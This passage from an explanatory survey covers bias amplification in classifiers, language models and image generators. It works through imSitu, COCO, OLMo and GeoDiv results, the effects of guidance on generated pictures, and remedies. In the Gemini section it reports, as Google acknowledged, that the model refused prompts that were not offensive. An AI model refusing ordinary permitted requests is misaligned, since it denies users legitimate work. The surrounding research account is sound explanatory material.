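Here *c* is the number of pictures with that verb and that agent. In the training pictures, the score for men cooking was 0.33. When the trained model labelled new pictures from the same collection, the score computed from its labels fell to 0.16.

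To summarise all the verbs in one number, they averaged the changes:

mean amplification = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ [*b*<sub>predicted</sub>(*o*, *g*) − *b*<sub>training</sub>(*o*, *g*)]

*N* is the number of verbs. The sum pairs each verb *o* with the gender *g* that has more than half of its training pictures, so cooking is paired with women and adds 0.84 − 0.67 = 0.17. A positive result means the majorities have grown on average.

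The mean amplification was 0.050, or 5 percentage points, and it was 7.2 points for verbs where one gender already had at least 70% of the pictures. Men's share of people "serving" fell from 40% to 12%, and their share of people "tuning" rose from 88% to 100%. Only 46% of verbs showed any amplification, so large increases for some verbs must have outweighed decreases for others. The figures for individual verbs are noisy, since there were probably only about 60 new pictures for each.

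Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in COCO, a benchmark set of captioned photographs. They inferred gender from the captions and looked at 66 kinds of object instead of verbs. The mean amplification was 3.6 points. Knives, forks and spoons already appeared with women more often than most objects did, and the model's labels strengthened that association. The labels also linked keyboards and computer mice with men more often than the data did.

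### Why the likeliest answer exaggerates

Suppose that women are 70% of the cooks in a set of training photographs and also in 100 new ones. In 60 of the new pictures the cook's face is visible, and the model correctly labels 42 women and 18 men. The other 40 show only a pair of hands and a pan. The model has nothing to go on except the overall rate, so it is 70% sure of "woman" each time. If it must choose one label and picks the likeliest, it will pick "woman" all 40 times. The total is then

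42 + 40 = 82 women in 100 pictures,

though the true number is 70. The estimate of 70% was right for the unclear pictures as a group. The error arises when the model turns that estimate into a single label.

Sampling avoids this by labelling a random 70% of the unclear pictures "woman" and the rest "man", which gives 42 + 28 = 70 women on average. But it makes more mistakes. Always choosing "woman" gives the right label for 28 of the 40 unclear pictures, while sampling gets only 40 × (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 23.2 right on average. A developer who judges models by accuracy therefore has a reason to prefer always choosing "woman", even though it amplifies the pattern in the data.

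In general, if *u* is the share of unclear pictures and *p* is the majority's share, this rule raises the majority's share by *u* × (1 − *p*), here 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. About half of the imSitu cooking pictures would have to be unclear to the model to account for the whole jump from 67% to 84%. That is plausible for a 2017 model that got both the verb and a given role right only 24% of the time.

Most pictures give at least a weak hint of the person's gender. Suppose a cook's forearms make "man" twice as likely as "woman". If 70% of cooks in the data are women, the forearms lower the odds of a woman from 7:3 to 7:6, so the model still predicts "woman". If only 60% are women, the odds fall from 6:4 to 6:8, and it predicts "man". A more lopsided pattern in the data therefore overrides more of the visible evidence, which probably helps explain why Zhao and colleagues found the most amplification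 in the most lopsided verbs.

Image generators have a setting called guidance, which makes pictures follow the prompt more closely. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) reports that guidance often increases the majority gender's share in pictures of an occupation. But researchers disagree about how much Stable Diffusion amplifies the gender imbalance in its training data.

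### When models amplify

Researchers cannot change the gender of people in photographs at will, which makes controlled experiments difficult. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) therefore created artificial groups. They took small pictures of clothes, animals and other things, divided the categories at random into two classes, and inverted some pictures to look like photographic negatives. The model had to identify each picture's class. By varying the share of pictures inverted in each class, the researchers controlled how well inversion predicted the class, from not at all to perfectly.

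The models consistently amplified links of intermediate strength. There was no amplification when the data was balanced, because there was no pattern to exaggerate, or when the link was perfect, because it could not get any stronger.

Amplification also depended on whether the group was easier to recognise than the class. In another experiment, Hall and colleagues blended a picture showing the class with one showing the group. Models weakened the bias in the data when the group picture was faint and strengthened it when the group picture dominated. Real photographs may often be like the second case, since a person's gender can be easier to see than a small tool in their hand. Something similar may happen with sound. *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (2026) links gender bias in models that process speech to their ability to recognise a speaker's gender by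 voice.

The timing of errors during training fits this explanation. Models learned the easy clue first and amplified the pattern most early on, then less as they learned to recognise the objects themselves. A developer who stops training early to save money may therefore release a more biased model.

Very small networks amplified the pattern a lot, presumably because they could learn little beyond the easy clue. Medium-sized networks amplified it least, and the largest ones amplified it more again. Hall and colleagues suggest that large networks have the capacity to use both kinds of clue and use the group to become more confident. Among the larger networks, amplification did rise with overconfidence (being right less often than the model's stated confidence implies), but the relation was weak overall.

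Once the training set was past a certain size, adding more data reduced amplification. Very small training sets also produced little amplification, probably because the models had not yet learned the pattern. All of these results come from binary classification of very small images, so they are more useful for understanding what causes amplification than for predicting how models in 2026 will behave.

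### Which way the error runs

A mean amplification of 4 points doesn't show what has gone wrong. A model may add a keyboard to its labels because it sees a man, or it may label a person "man" because it sees a keyboard. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, separate the two errors by holding one side at its true value:

gender to object = *P*(model labels keyboard | man present) − *P*(keyboard present | man present)

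object to gender = *P*(model labels man | keyboard present) − *P*(man present | keyboard present)

The vertical bar means "given that". The sign is reversed for pairs that occur together less often than expected by chance, so a positive value always means a stronger pattern. The full measure averages these values over all pairs.

Wang and Russakovsky applied this to the labels that Zhao and colleagues' model had given to COCO pictures. Men appear in 70% of the training pictures with keyboards, but when the model predicted a keyboard, it labelled the person a man 83% of the time. The model predicted keyboards too rarely in pictures of men (0.20% instead of 0.32%), but it labelled the person a man too often in pictures with keyboards (78% instead of 70%). The exaggeration therefore came from errors in recognising gender, and a better keyboard detector would not have fixed it.

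The older measure can even get the direction of a change in bias wrong. Men make up about 71% of the people in COCO but appear in only 56% of its pictures with ovens, so ovens go with women more often than chance would suggest. Zhao and colleagues' rule still counts ovens as male, because 56% is more than half. When the model strengthened the link between ovens and women, the older measure recorded a 10-point drop in bias.

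The older measure was also misleading when the people in the photographs were hidden. Wang and Russakovsky covered them with masks, so a newly trained model had to guess gender from the objects. Amplification from object to gender rose from 0.027 to 0.049, while amplification from gender to object fell from 0.001 to −0.005. The older measure combined the two and nearly doubled, which could lead a developer to think that masking had made both worse.

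Results also vary by chance. Models that start from different random settings can be equally accurate and still differ a good deal in amplification. Wang and Russakovsky surveyed 48 papers on fairness and found that 25 gave no error bars. *DPA* (2024) adds that a model's ordinary mistakes can affect measured amplification, and proposes a measure that accounts for accuracy.

### When a model's labels become training data

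If people post a model's labels online, a later model may learn from them. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) simulated this with imSitu. They trained a model on 20,000 pictures, then in each round added 5,000 more and trained a new model on the whole set. In one version, the latest model labelled 80% of the new pictures and people labelled the rest.

The researchers followed verbs for which women were 60% to 80% of the agents. Women's share rose from about 70% in the original data to 90% in the first model's labels. After 16 rounds it reached 97%, or 95% when people labelled half of the new pictures. Most of the exaggeration happened in the first step, before any feedback. Men's share rose in the same way for verbs with mostly male agents.

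Feedback need not run away like this. Taori and Hashimoto proved that, under certain conditions, the total amplification can never exceed

[(*m* + *k*) ÷ *m*] × *δ*,

where each round adds *m* examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the model, and *δ* is the most by which a single model departs from its own training data. With 80% machine labels the factor is 5. Since the first imSitu model was already about 20 points off, the limit is 100 points, which rules nothing out. A model that reproduces its data closely has a small *δ* and stays near the original pattern however many rounds follow. In a second experiment, half of the pictures showed dogs and the classifier was much more accurate. After 90 rounds with 80% machine labels, the share of pictures it labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 points.

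For text, the result depended on how the model chose its words. Taori and Hashimoto trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, partly on its own sentences for 13 rounds and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. The average number per text rose from 2.5 to 5.7 when the model searched for the most likely sentence, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 when it sampled. Toxic language did not increase with either method, and it became rarer with the search, so exaggeration can also make uncommon features of the data rarer.

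These simulations assume that people keep taking the same kinds of photograph and that nobody corrects the machine's labels. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that people also feed bias back into models by adopting a model's biases and acting on them, which creates biased data for the next model. That is plausible, and it matters more as the share of machine-written training text grows. But the dog experiment shows that biases do not have to compound with each generation.

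### From photographs to written stories

Language models are harder to test, because developers seldom publish their training text. The Allen Institute for AI did publish Dolma, the text it used to train OLMo. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, counted words such as "she" and "his" in Dolma sentences that mention any of 220 occupations. Only 28 appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The researchers then had three versions of OLMo write more than three million texts about people in these jobs.

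In Dolma, the average occupation was 25 percentage points away from an even split between men and women. In the output of the base model, which had only been pretrained, the distance was 35 points, mostly because women appeared even less often. Training on example instructions and answers reduced it to 21 points. In the final version, which had also learned from preferences between answers, it was 25 points, the same as in Dolma, but this model wrote about women more than men in most occupations. Compared with Dolma, women's share rose by 52 points in the life and social sciences but by only 10 in construction. Instruction tuning therefore changed the overall gender balance more than it removed the association between some jobs and men.

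Choosing the most likely answer cannot fully explain why the base model amplified the gender imbalance, because it did so even when it sampled at the normal temperature. Other sampling settings made little difference. Part of the increase may come from how the texts were counted. Thaler and colleagues discarded generated texts that mentioned both genders but did not do so for Dolma, and leaving out mixed texts tends to increase the majority gender's share. The prompts also differed from the sentences in which occupations usually appear.

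In a follow-up, *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked a newer model, OLMo 3, for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating their gender. This time the base model already made more of the workers women than US labour statistics would suggest, except in the most male-dominated jobs. Each stage of post-training then raised the odds of a woman further, to 2.31, 2.77 and finally 3.14 times the base model's. For an occupation that the base model split evenly, odds 3.14 times as high would mean women in about 76% of stories.

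Gadhia and colleagues searched the data for the first of these stages but did not find the cause. Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7%, and most of the 15 occupations appeared more often with men. Some of the first jump may be due to the prompts, because the base model had to continue a description while the later versions received an instruction. This difference does not affect the rise from 2.31 to 3.14. The ranking of jobs by gender persisted through all the stages, so the model kept its occupational stereotypes while writing about more women overall.

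Counting men and women can miss other stereotypes, such as those about age. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) studied the apparent ages of women and men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. Women consistently looked younger than men. Among celebrities on the film site IMDb, whose real ages are known, women were 6.5 years younger on average. US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men. In sales, women were older than men in every census year examined, yet men looked older in Google's pictures of sales jobs.

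Language models have picked up the same association. In GPT-2, the more strongly a social category was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87. Nature Asia (2025) reports that when ChatGPT wrote about 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations, it made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average. When it then graded the résumés, it rated older men more highly. These results do not show amplification in the strict sense, because nobody outside OpenAI can compare ChatGPT's output with its training data. The comparison with the census shows that online pictures were already distorted before any model learned from them.

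### Remedies and what they cost

Zhao and colleagues' own remedy leaves the trained model alone and corrects its labels afterwards. For each verb, men's share of the labels must stay within 5 points of their share in the training data:

*b*<sub>training</sub> − 0.05 ≤ men's share of the labels ≤ *b*<sub>training</sub> + 0.05

No single picture can break this rule, so the method works on the whole batch at once. It labels every picture, finds the verbs outside the limits, adds a small penalty to the overused gender for those verbs, and labels everything again, up to 100 times. The first labels to change are those for which the model scored the two genders almost equally. The table gives the results on test pictures.

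| Collection | Amplification before | Amplification after | Recognition score before | Recognition score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| imSitu | 0.042 | 0.025 | 24.14% | 24.01% |
| COCO | 0.040 | 0.021 | 45.40% | 45.38% |

The method barely reduces accuracy, but some of its benefits are also small. In imSitu, 102 of the 212 verbs still broke the limits, down from 149, and men's share of the cooks rose only from 16% to 20%, far short of 33%. It also needs a large batch of pictures, so it cannot correct a single photograph that a user uploads.

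Wang and Russakovsky got a better result on COCO with a simpler change. The model labelled 75.6% of people as men, though only 71.2% were. They raised the confidence threshold for predicting "man" until the two shares matched, and mean amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. This was measured with the older formula, in which increases for some objects can cancel decreases for others, so the model may still greatly exaggerate or understate the gender pattern for individual objects.

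Rebalancing changes the training data instead. A developer can discard pictures of the majority, give the minority's pictures more weight, or collect more of them, until each verb has as many men as women. Hall and colleagues' result for balanced data suggests this should prevent amplification. In photographs of celebrities, Wang and Russakovsky found that changing the ratio of majority to minority pictures made a clear difference to amplification, while changing the type of network did not.

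Discarding pictures can remove much of the data, though. Balancing the cooking pictures this way would leave 66 of every 100, and balancing "tuning", with 88% men, would leave only 24. Creating new examples avoids that loss. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) does this for automated scoring of pupils learning English, where having few examples from these pupils can lead a model to widen existing differences in scores.

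Counterfactual data augmentation creates new examples by swapping genders. For each sentence like "She fixed the engine", a program adds "He fixed the engine", so that the job no longer predicts the gender. This is easy with text, except for names and sentences about subjects like pregnancy. Swapping the gender in a photograph's caption makes the caption false, because the picture still shows a woman.

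Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, tried a related method that keeps the captions true. They replaced gendered words with neutral ones, so that "A woman walking her dog" became "A person walking their dog", and gave several image-text models one more pass of training on these captions. Most scores barely changed, but one model found the right picture for a caption 50.2% of the time, down from 54.4%. Another model's score for judging statements about pairs of pictures fell from 82.4% to 81.0%.

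The benefits were mixed. On several tasks, accuracy differed less between questions about men, women and people of unstated gender. But after training the models further for particular tasks, the researchers found no consistent effect on bias amplification. Most experiments were run only once, which matters because this measure varies so much by chance. Changing the labels a model is allowed to give may reduce the bias more effectively. Wang and Russakovsky point out that a captioning program that always writes "person" can't amplify bias from object to gender, though its captions tell users less.

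Developers still have to try these remedies one by one. As *Position* (2026) argues, no theory yet predicts which change to the training data would produce a desired pattern in the model.

### No amplification, but someone else's pattern

A model that does not amplify bias still repeats the bias in its data. Wang and Russakovsky give the example of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. It showed almost no amplification between two racial groups, yet it wrongly marked people as high-risk at very different rates in each group. The arrest records behind such predictions may reflect unequal policing, and a model that matched them perfectly would reproduce that inequality.

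For open-ended text, the measured amplification depends on the chosen baseline. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in "he" or "she" in sentences about occupations. Amplification from job to pronoun was 0.137 measured against an even split, 0.037 against the pattern in English Wikipedia, and −0.125 against the US workforce. The same answers therefore amplified bias relative to the first two baselines and reduced it relative to the third. Wang and Russakovsky note that the right baseline depends on the culture where people use the model, but Thaler, Gadhia, Guilbeault and their colleagues all compared their results with American statistics. Thaler and colleagues did so deliberately, because Dolma is mostly English and leans towards Western countries.

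Suppose the model in the earlier example of 100 cooks learned from a country where 70% of photographed cooks are women, but someone uses it in a country where the split is even. It correctly finds 30 women in the 60 clear pictures. In the 40 unclear ones, it samples labels at the rate it learned and labels 28 as women, for a total of 58 instead of 50. If it always chose the most likely label, it would label all 40 as women, for a total of 70. Sampling removes the 12 extra women caused by the decision rule, but not the 8 caused by training on another country's photographs.

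Constrained prediction would not remove those 8 points either, because its target is the training country's ratio. If the model labelled all 100 pictures correctly, the method would raise the share labelled as women from 50% to at least 65%. Rebalancing to equal numbers would happen to work here, but it would fail in a third country where most cooks are men. To correct the error in general, a developer needs labelled pictures from the country where people will use the model, or at least a reliable count of how many men and women do each activity there.

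## Image generators: how countries are pictured, and attempts to correct it

An image generator has to invent whatever its prompt leaves out. The prompt "a photo of a car in Nigeria", for example, doesn't specify the type of road. *GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that four open generators showed a dirt or gravel road in 77% of pictures of cars in Nigeria, and a paved road in 85% of pictures of cars in the United States.

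Naming a country in a prompt changes the picture, but often into a narrow and shabby version of the place. Rewriting prompts can widen the range of pictures, and this worked well in one small test. But a correction that ignores the time and place in a prompt can produce plainly false pictures, as Google's did in 2024. Researchers also use different standards for a correct mix.

### Scoring 160,000 pictures

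*GeoDiv* covers four image generators that anyone can download, Stable Diffusion 2.1, 3 and 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. Each model made 250 pictures for every combination of 16 countries and 10 kinds of object, such as houses, stoves and dogs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that can answer questions about pictures, scored them.

Gemini scored each picture from 1 to 5 on affluence, the wealth visible in the whole scene (from impoverished to luxurious), and on maintenance, the condition of the object itself (from severely damaged to excellent). The two scores can differ. A clay pot on muddy ground in Nigeria scored 1 for affluence and 4 for maintenance, while a dusty sports car in Egypt scored 5 for affluence and 2 for maintenance.

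The researchers also measured how much the pictures varied. Language models wrote questions with fixed lists of answers, such as whether a roof is flat or sloped, and Gemini answered them for each picture. The diversity score for a question is

diversity = (e<sup>*H*</sup> − 1) ÷ (*n* − 1), where *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Here *n* is the number of possible answers and *p* is the share of pictures with each answer. The score is 0 if every picture gets the same answer and 1 if all answers are equally common. For example, 99% of the Egyptian houses in Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures were stone, one of six possible materials. If the other 1% were all brick, *H* would be 0.056 and the score would be 0.058 ÷ 5, or about 0.01. The same formula measures the spread of the 1-to-5 marks for affluence and maintenance.

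People checked a sample of Gemini's scores. On 240 questions about what a picture showed, Gemini agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 86% of the time. People in 14 of the countries also rated pictures of their own country for affluence and maintenance. Their ratings had a rank correlation with Gemini's of 0.76 for affluence and 0.69 for maintenance, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pictures identically. The correlation was lower in some countries, falling to 0.37 for maintenance in the United Kingdom. The researchers could not find raters in Nigeria or Turkey, so nobody from Nigeria checked some of the study's most striking results.

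A rank correlation also cannot show whether Gemini scores all pictures of a country too low. Gemini learned from web data too, so it might rate a scene as poorer only because it recognises it as Indian. A second vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, gave similar diversity scores, but it may have learned the same associations.

### Poor countries and identical suburbs

The generators showed India, Nigeria and Colombia as the poorest of the 16 countries, with average scores of 2.31 for affluence and 3.34 for maintenance. They showed Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom as the richest, with averages of 3.53 for affluence and 4.30 for maintenance. Many differences were nearly absolute. Stable Diffusion 3.5 showed stoves with several burners in the United Kingdom and the United States, but with only one in India, Nigeria and Egypt. Most models showed only grass in American backyards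 and only dirt or gravel in Nigerian ones.

FLUX.1 has a different fault. Its Nigerian houses scored 4.15 for affluence and 4.99 for maintenance, compared with 1.74 and 2.02 for those from Stable Diffusion 2.1. But it drew multi-storey houses with chimneys and porches in every country, and almost always with lawns, so its Nigerian houses look like those of a wealthy Western suburb. A developer who looked only at average affluence might think that FLUX.1 had solved the problem. (Its Nigerian cars still mostly stood on unpaved ground.)

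Newer models have tended to produce less varied pictures. Averaged over all the diversity measures, Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 0.43, version 3 scored 0.37, version 3.5 scored 0.35 and FLUX.1 scored 0.32. Real photographs vary more. In GeoDE, the set of commissioned photographs described earlier, the objects scored 0.60 for diversity, compared with 0.44 in the generated pictures, and the difference in maintenance was larger. For affluence, however, GeoDE scored only slightly higher than the generators, so a low diversity score for affluence does not by itself show that a generator is less varied than real photographs. GeoDE's contributors may also have been too similar in income to show the full range.

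The 77% figure is similarly limited, because many Nigerian roads are unpaved and the study did not compare the generated roads with a count of real ones. It shows that the generators associate Nigeria with dirt roads, but not how much they exaggerate. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for the commercial generators of late 2026.

### From no country to a named one

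*Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examined what Stable Diffusion draws when a prompt names no place. It compared pictures of household objects generated without a location to pictures generated for North America, Asia and Africa, using CLIP to find which continent's pictures they most resembled. North America was the closest match for 96% of kitchens, 99% of front doors and all of the backyards. Europe was not one of the options, so some of these kitchens may be better described as Western than as North American.

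Adding a nationality to the prompt brought in other stereotypes. "An American man with his car" produced a shiny new car, while replacing "American" with "Ethiopian" produced a broken one. More specific requests did not always help. When the researchers asked for an African man and his mansion, the model still produced a simple hut or a broken structure. When they asked for a *wealthy* African man and his house, the man wore a suit but the house did not improve. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples do not show how often it occurs.

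Hall, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *DIG In*, measured the effect of naming a place. They compared pictures from five generators with real photographs from GeoDE, using two quantities:

realism = share of generated pictures that closely resemble some real picture

coverage = share of real pictures that closely resemble some generated picture

A generator that draws the same convincing car every time has high realism and low coverage. When prompts named no region, both measures were fairly similar for all regions. Naming a region lowered both measures for all but one generator, and results tended to be worse for Africa, East Asia and West Asia than for Europe and the Americas. Generated images of cars in Africa almost all showed boxy SUVs in rural or desert scenes, which are rare among the real photographs.

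Naming a country instead of a region generally increased coverage. Pictures of cars in African countries then included saloons as well as SUVs, though most were still set in the countryside. Some systems also failed at times to show the requested object. Among the pictures that matched their prompts worst, those meant to show a bag in a given country often showed the country's flag instead.

### Few pictures, many of them by visitors

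Naming a country helps so little partly because a generator may have few pictures of it to learn from. Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023), in *Flickr Africa*, searched Flickr for every African country by name. They found 7,303 photographs with location tags for Sierra Leone and 129,518 for Switzerland, which has about the same population. Searching by name can also return photographs from other places. Of the location-tagged photographs returned for "Chad", 55% were from the United States and only 5% from Chad, presumably because Chad is also a man's name.

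Visitors took many of the pictures that do exist. In a random sample of 2,000 photographs from each of eight countries, foreigners took about 2.7 times as many as locals in Sierra Leone and more than four times as many in Djibouti. In Switzerland, foreigners took about 31% fewer. These figures rely on the home location in each photographer's profile, so an emigrant visiting family in Freetown counts as a foreigner.

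Crowdworkers found that African and European photographs were about equally likely to be outdoors (78% and 79%) and in public places (both 90%), so the study does not show that visitors photograph stereotypes. Few photographs from either continent show the inside of people's homes. A tenth of Switzerland's large collection still provides thousands of private scenes, while a tenth of Sierra Leone's provides a few hundred.

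More pictures would help only in part. A study of captions by Basu, Bahl and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.54 between how often a country appears in Re-LAION and how varied its pictures are. They also found that the generator itself loses variety. For the same objects and countries, real pictures were on average 2.7 times as diverse as those from Stable Diffusion 1.3. The generated pictures were moderately realistic but covered almost none of the real pictures' range on any continent.

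### How guidance narrows a picture of a country

Guidance, the setting that makes a generator follow its prompt more closely, probably accounts for some of this loss. A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it in steps. At each step it makes one prediction with the prompt, *c*, and one without it, *u*. It then moves beyond the first, away from the second:

guided prediction = *u* + *w* × (*c* − *u*)

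With *w* = 1, the model uses the prediction for the prompt unchanged. Larger values exaggerate whatever distinguishes pictures that match the prompt from pictures in general. Hall, Ross and colleagues used a value of 7 for the Stable Diffusion models they tested.

Suppose that 40% of the training pictures matching "a car in Nigeria" show a dirt road, compared with 20% of all training pictures. In an idealised version of guidance with *w* = 2, the model squares each share for the prompt and divides it by the overall share. This gives 0.4² ÷ 0.2 = 0.80 for dirt roads and 0.6² ÷ 0.8 = 0.45 for everything else. Dirt roads then appear in

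0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.45) = 64% of the pictures.

With *w* = 3, the share is 83%. Real generators follow this calculation only loosely, but it shows how a generator that has correctly learned that a country has more dirt roads than average can end up putting them in nearly every picture of that country. It also explains why the effect would be strongest for countries whose pictures differ most from the Western ones that fill the training set.

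### The dispute over amplification

This calculation suggests that generators amplify their data, but researchers disagree about how much in practice. The most careful comparison, *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023), examined gender across 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and its training data, LAION. For each occupation, it compared 500 training pictures whose captions mentioned the occupation with 500 generated pictures for each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". On average, the generated pictures were 12.57 percentage points further from an even gender split than the training pictures.

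The researchers then noticed that the captions differed from the prompts. About 60% of the captions stated the person's gender, more often when it was unusual for the job. Captions identified 68% of female mechanics as women but only 30% of male mechanics as men. A prompt for "a mechanic" is therefore most like the captions that mention no gender, and the pictures with those captions show a larger share of men. Some words also had different meanings. A "president" in a caption might run a business association, while the generator usually drew a head of state.

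Seshadri and colleagues corrected for these differences in stages.

| Comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that state no gender | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompt | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure is low partly because most of those captions specify a gender. For captions that do not, it was 2.05 points. Both figures are still significantly above zero. With both restrictions, amplification for two of the four prompts could have been due to chance, but it was still 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of" a worker.

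About a third of the original amplification therefore remains when the wording is matched as closely as possible without changing the prompts. The researchers attribute at least some of this to other wording differences that they could not remove. They also mention that Friedrich and colleagues found amplification in Stable Diffusion by matching prompts directly to training pictures rather than through captions.

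The correction does more to explain the exaggeration than to reduce it for users. The first four rows of the table use the same generated pictures and change only the training pictures they are compared with. Someone who types "a mechanic" still gets pictures with a higher share of men than LAION's pictures of mechanics. But if the gap comes from captions, developers could rewrite the captions to resemble real prompts, as Seshadri and colleagues suggest.

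The study did not test countries, but the same thing may well happen with them, since travellers probably name the country in a caption more often than local sellers do. A model could then learn to connect "a car in Nigeria" with pictures that are more rural than the Nigerian car pictures in its data overall. Basu, Bahl and colleagues partly allowed for this by comparing generated pictures only with real ones whose short captions named the country. They still found the large loss of variety, so differences in caption wording are unlikely to explain all of it.

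### Adding what the user left out

Companies have mostly tried to correct pictures of people. In July 2022, OpenAI changed its generator DALL-E 2 to produce a wider range of people when a prompt, such as "firefighter", does not specify race or gender. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. That ratio could describe a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%, so it does not show how varied the pictures became.

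OpenAI described the change only as a technique applied "at the system level". One way to do this is to add words to the prompt without telling the user, so that "a firefighter" reaches the image model as "a female firefighter" or "an Asian firefighter". This doesn't require retraining the model, but the added words can interfere with the user's own. On the day of the change, the data scientist Max Woolf complained that DALL-E 2 was following his prompts less accurately. NBC News' *No quick fix* reported that other testers had the same problem and suspected the diversity fix was the cause.

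Bianchi and colleagues found that, after the change, DALL-E drew people with a range of skin tones in most jobs, but objects still looked North American when the prompt gave no location. The model drew a simpler, more worn house beside an African man than beside an American man. When a single prompt asked for both men next to a house, it drew an American house in good condition.

Other corrections dealt with side effects of OpenAI's own filters. The company had removed sexual and violent pictures from the training data, and OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that models trained on the filtered data sometimes produced more images of men and fewer of women. Like the CLIP filters that discard non-English captions, these filters had unintentionally changed who appeared in the data. OpenAI developed a method to counteract the effect. For DALL·E 3, it loosened its broad filters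 and used narrower ones for the worst material, which reduced the bias against generating women, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

### Gemini in February 2024

Google's attempt at the same kind of correction failed publicly. In early February 2024, it let its chatbot Gemini create pictures of people. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) reports that within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complaining that Gemini seemed to refuse to draw white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

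The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president in charge of Google Search, apologised in a blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He acknowledged that some pictures were inaccurate or even offensive and gave two causes, which Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes. Google had tried to make Gemini show a wide range of people, but this "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused prompts that were not offensive.

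The first cause matters most for pictures of countries. A prompt for a firefighter leaves the person's background open, so a varied set of pictures is reasonable, but a prompt for a German soldier in 1943 largely settles it through the time and place, even without mentioning race. A system that checks only whether the prompt states a background will treat the two alike. For the same reason, it might fill a wedding in rural Japan with guests from every continent. Avoiding this requires information about what a place and period imply, which the system learns from the same skewed data that made the correction necessary.

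### Balancing by measured gaps

A more targeted method is to measure which kinds of picture are rare and request more of them. Basu, Singh and colleagues tested this on pictures of India, which had some of the lowest affluence scores. They used Gemini's scores to find how often each of the five affluence levels appeared, then wrote prompts naming each level and generated pictures in inverse proportion to those frequencies. If level 2 had appeared six times as often as level 4, for example, they would request six pictures at level 4 for each one at level 2.

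Annotators from India rated the old and new pictures. The diversity of affluence rose from 0.56 to 0.94 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 0.62 to 0.87 for Stable Diffusion 3 and from 0.52 to 0.88 for FLUX.1. These models can draw a wide range of Indian homes when prompted to. This result is more encouraging than that of Bianchi and colleagues, who could not get an older model to draw an African mansion.

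The test is narrow because it measures success by the same quantity the new prompts were written to change. The prosperous houses in the new pictures could still all have the same Western porch. The method also works on a batch of pictures, but most users ask for one or a few. A company could apply it across all its users by randomly choosing a level of affluence for each request, but then some people who asked for "a house in India" would get a mansion and others a ruin.

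### Changing the generator itself

Lowering the guidance strength *w* should bring back some variety, since with *w* = 1 the model in the earlier example draws dirt roads in 40% of its pictures, as in its data. However, the pictures then match their prompts less well. Raising *w* does not solve the opposite problem of missing objects. Hall, Ross and colleagues found that stronger guidance did not significantly improve how consistently the object appeared.

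Another option is to steer generators towards variety directly. The Vendi score measures roughly how many distinct pictures a set contains, so 100 near-copies count as about one. According to Basu, Bahl and colleagues, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (2024) used it to guide generation towards more geographically diverse pictures. However, the score rises with any difference between pictures, including differences that have nothing to do with the country. Basu, Singh and colleagues found that it had a correlation of 0.56 with their measure of variety in objects but only 0.06 with variety in how well maintained things looked, so a generator could raise its score by drawing cars in more colours even if every car still looked battered.

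Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen pictures, changes what the model draws by default, and the effects depend on who chooses the pictures and why. Hall, Ross and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 generally had lower realism and coverage than the older version 1.5, and suspected that extra training on attractive pictures had moved it away from ordinary scenes. Such training could also explain why FLUX.1 draws uniformly polished houses. Fine-tuning on ordinary photographs by local people, such as those in GeoDE, should have the opposite effect. But GeoDE shows objects in close-up, and a model tuned on it might learn that framing too.

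### Which mix would be right?

These remedies all need a target, and the targets have differed. OpenAI wanted its pictures of people to reflect the world's population. Bianchi and colleagues compared occupations with American labour statistics, partly because the training data was assembled in the United States. Basu, Singh and colleagues treated an even spread across all levels of wealth as the ideal.

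The choice of standard makes a large difference. In Bianchi and colleagues' test, 99% of the software developers Stable Diffusion drew appeared white, compared with 56% of real developers in the United States. An even split among the study's three racial categories would be 33%. A generator that drew 45% of developers as white would show too few white developers relative to the US workforce and too many relative to an even split.

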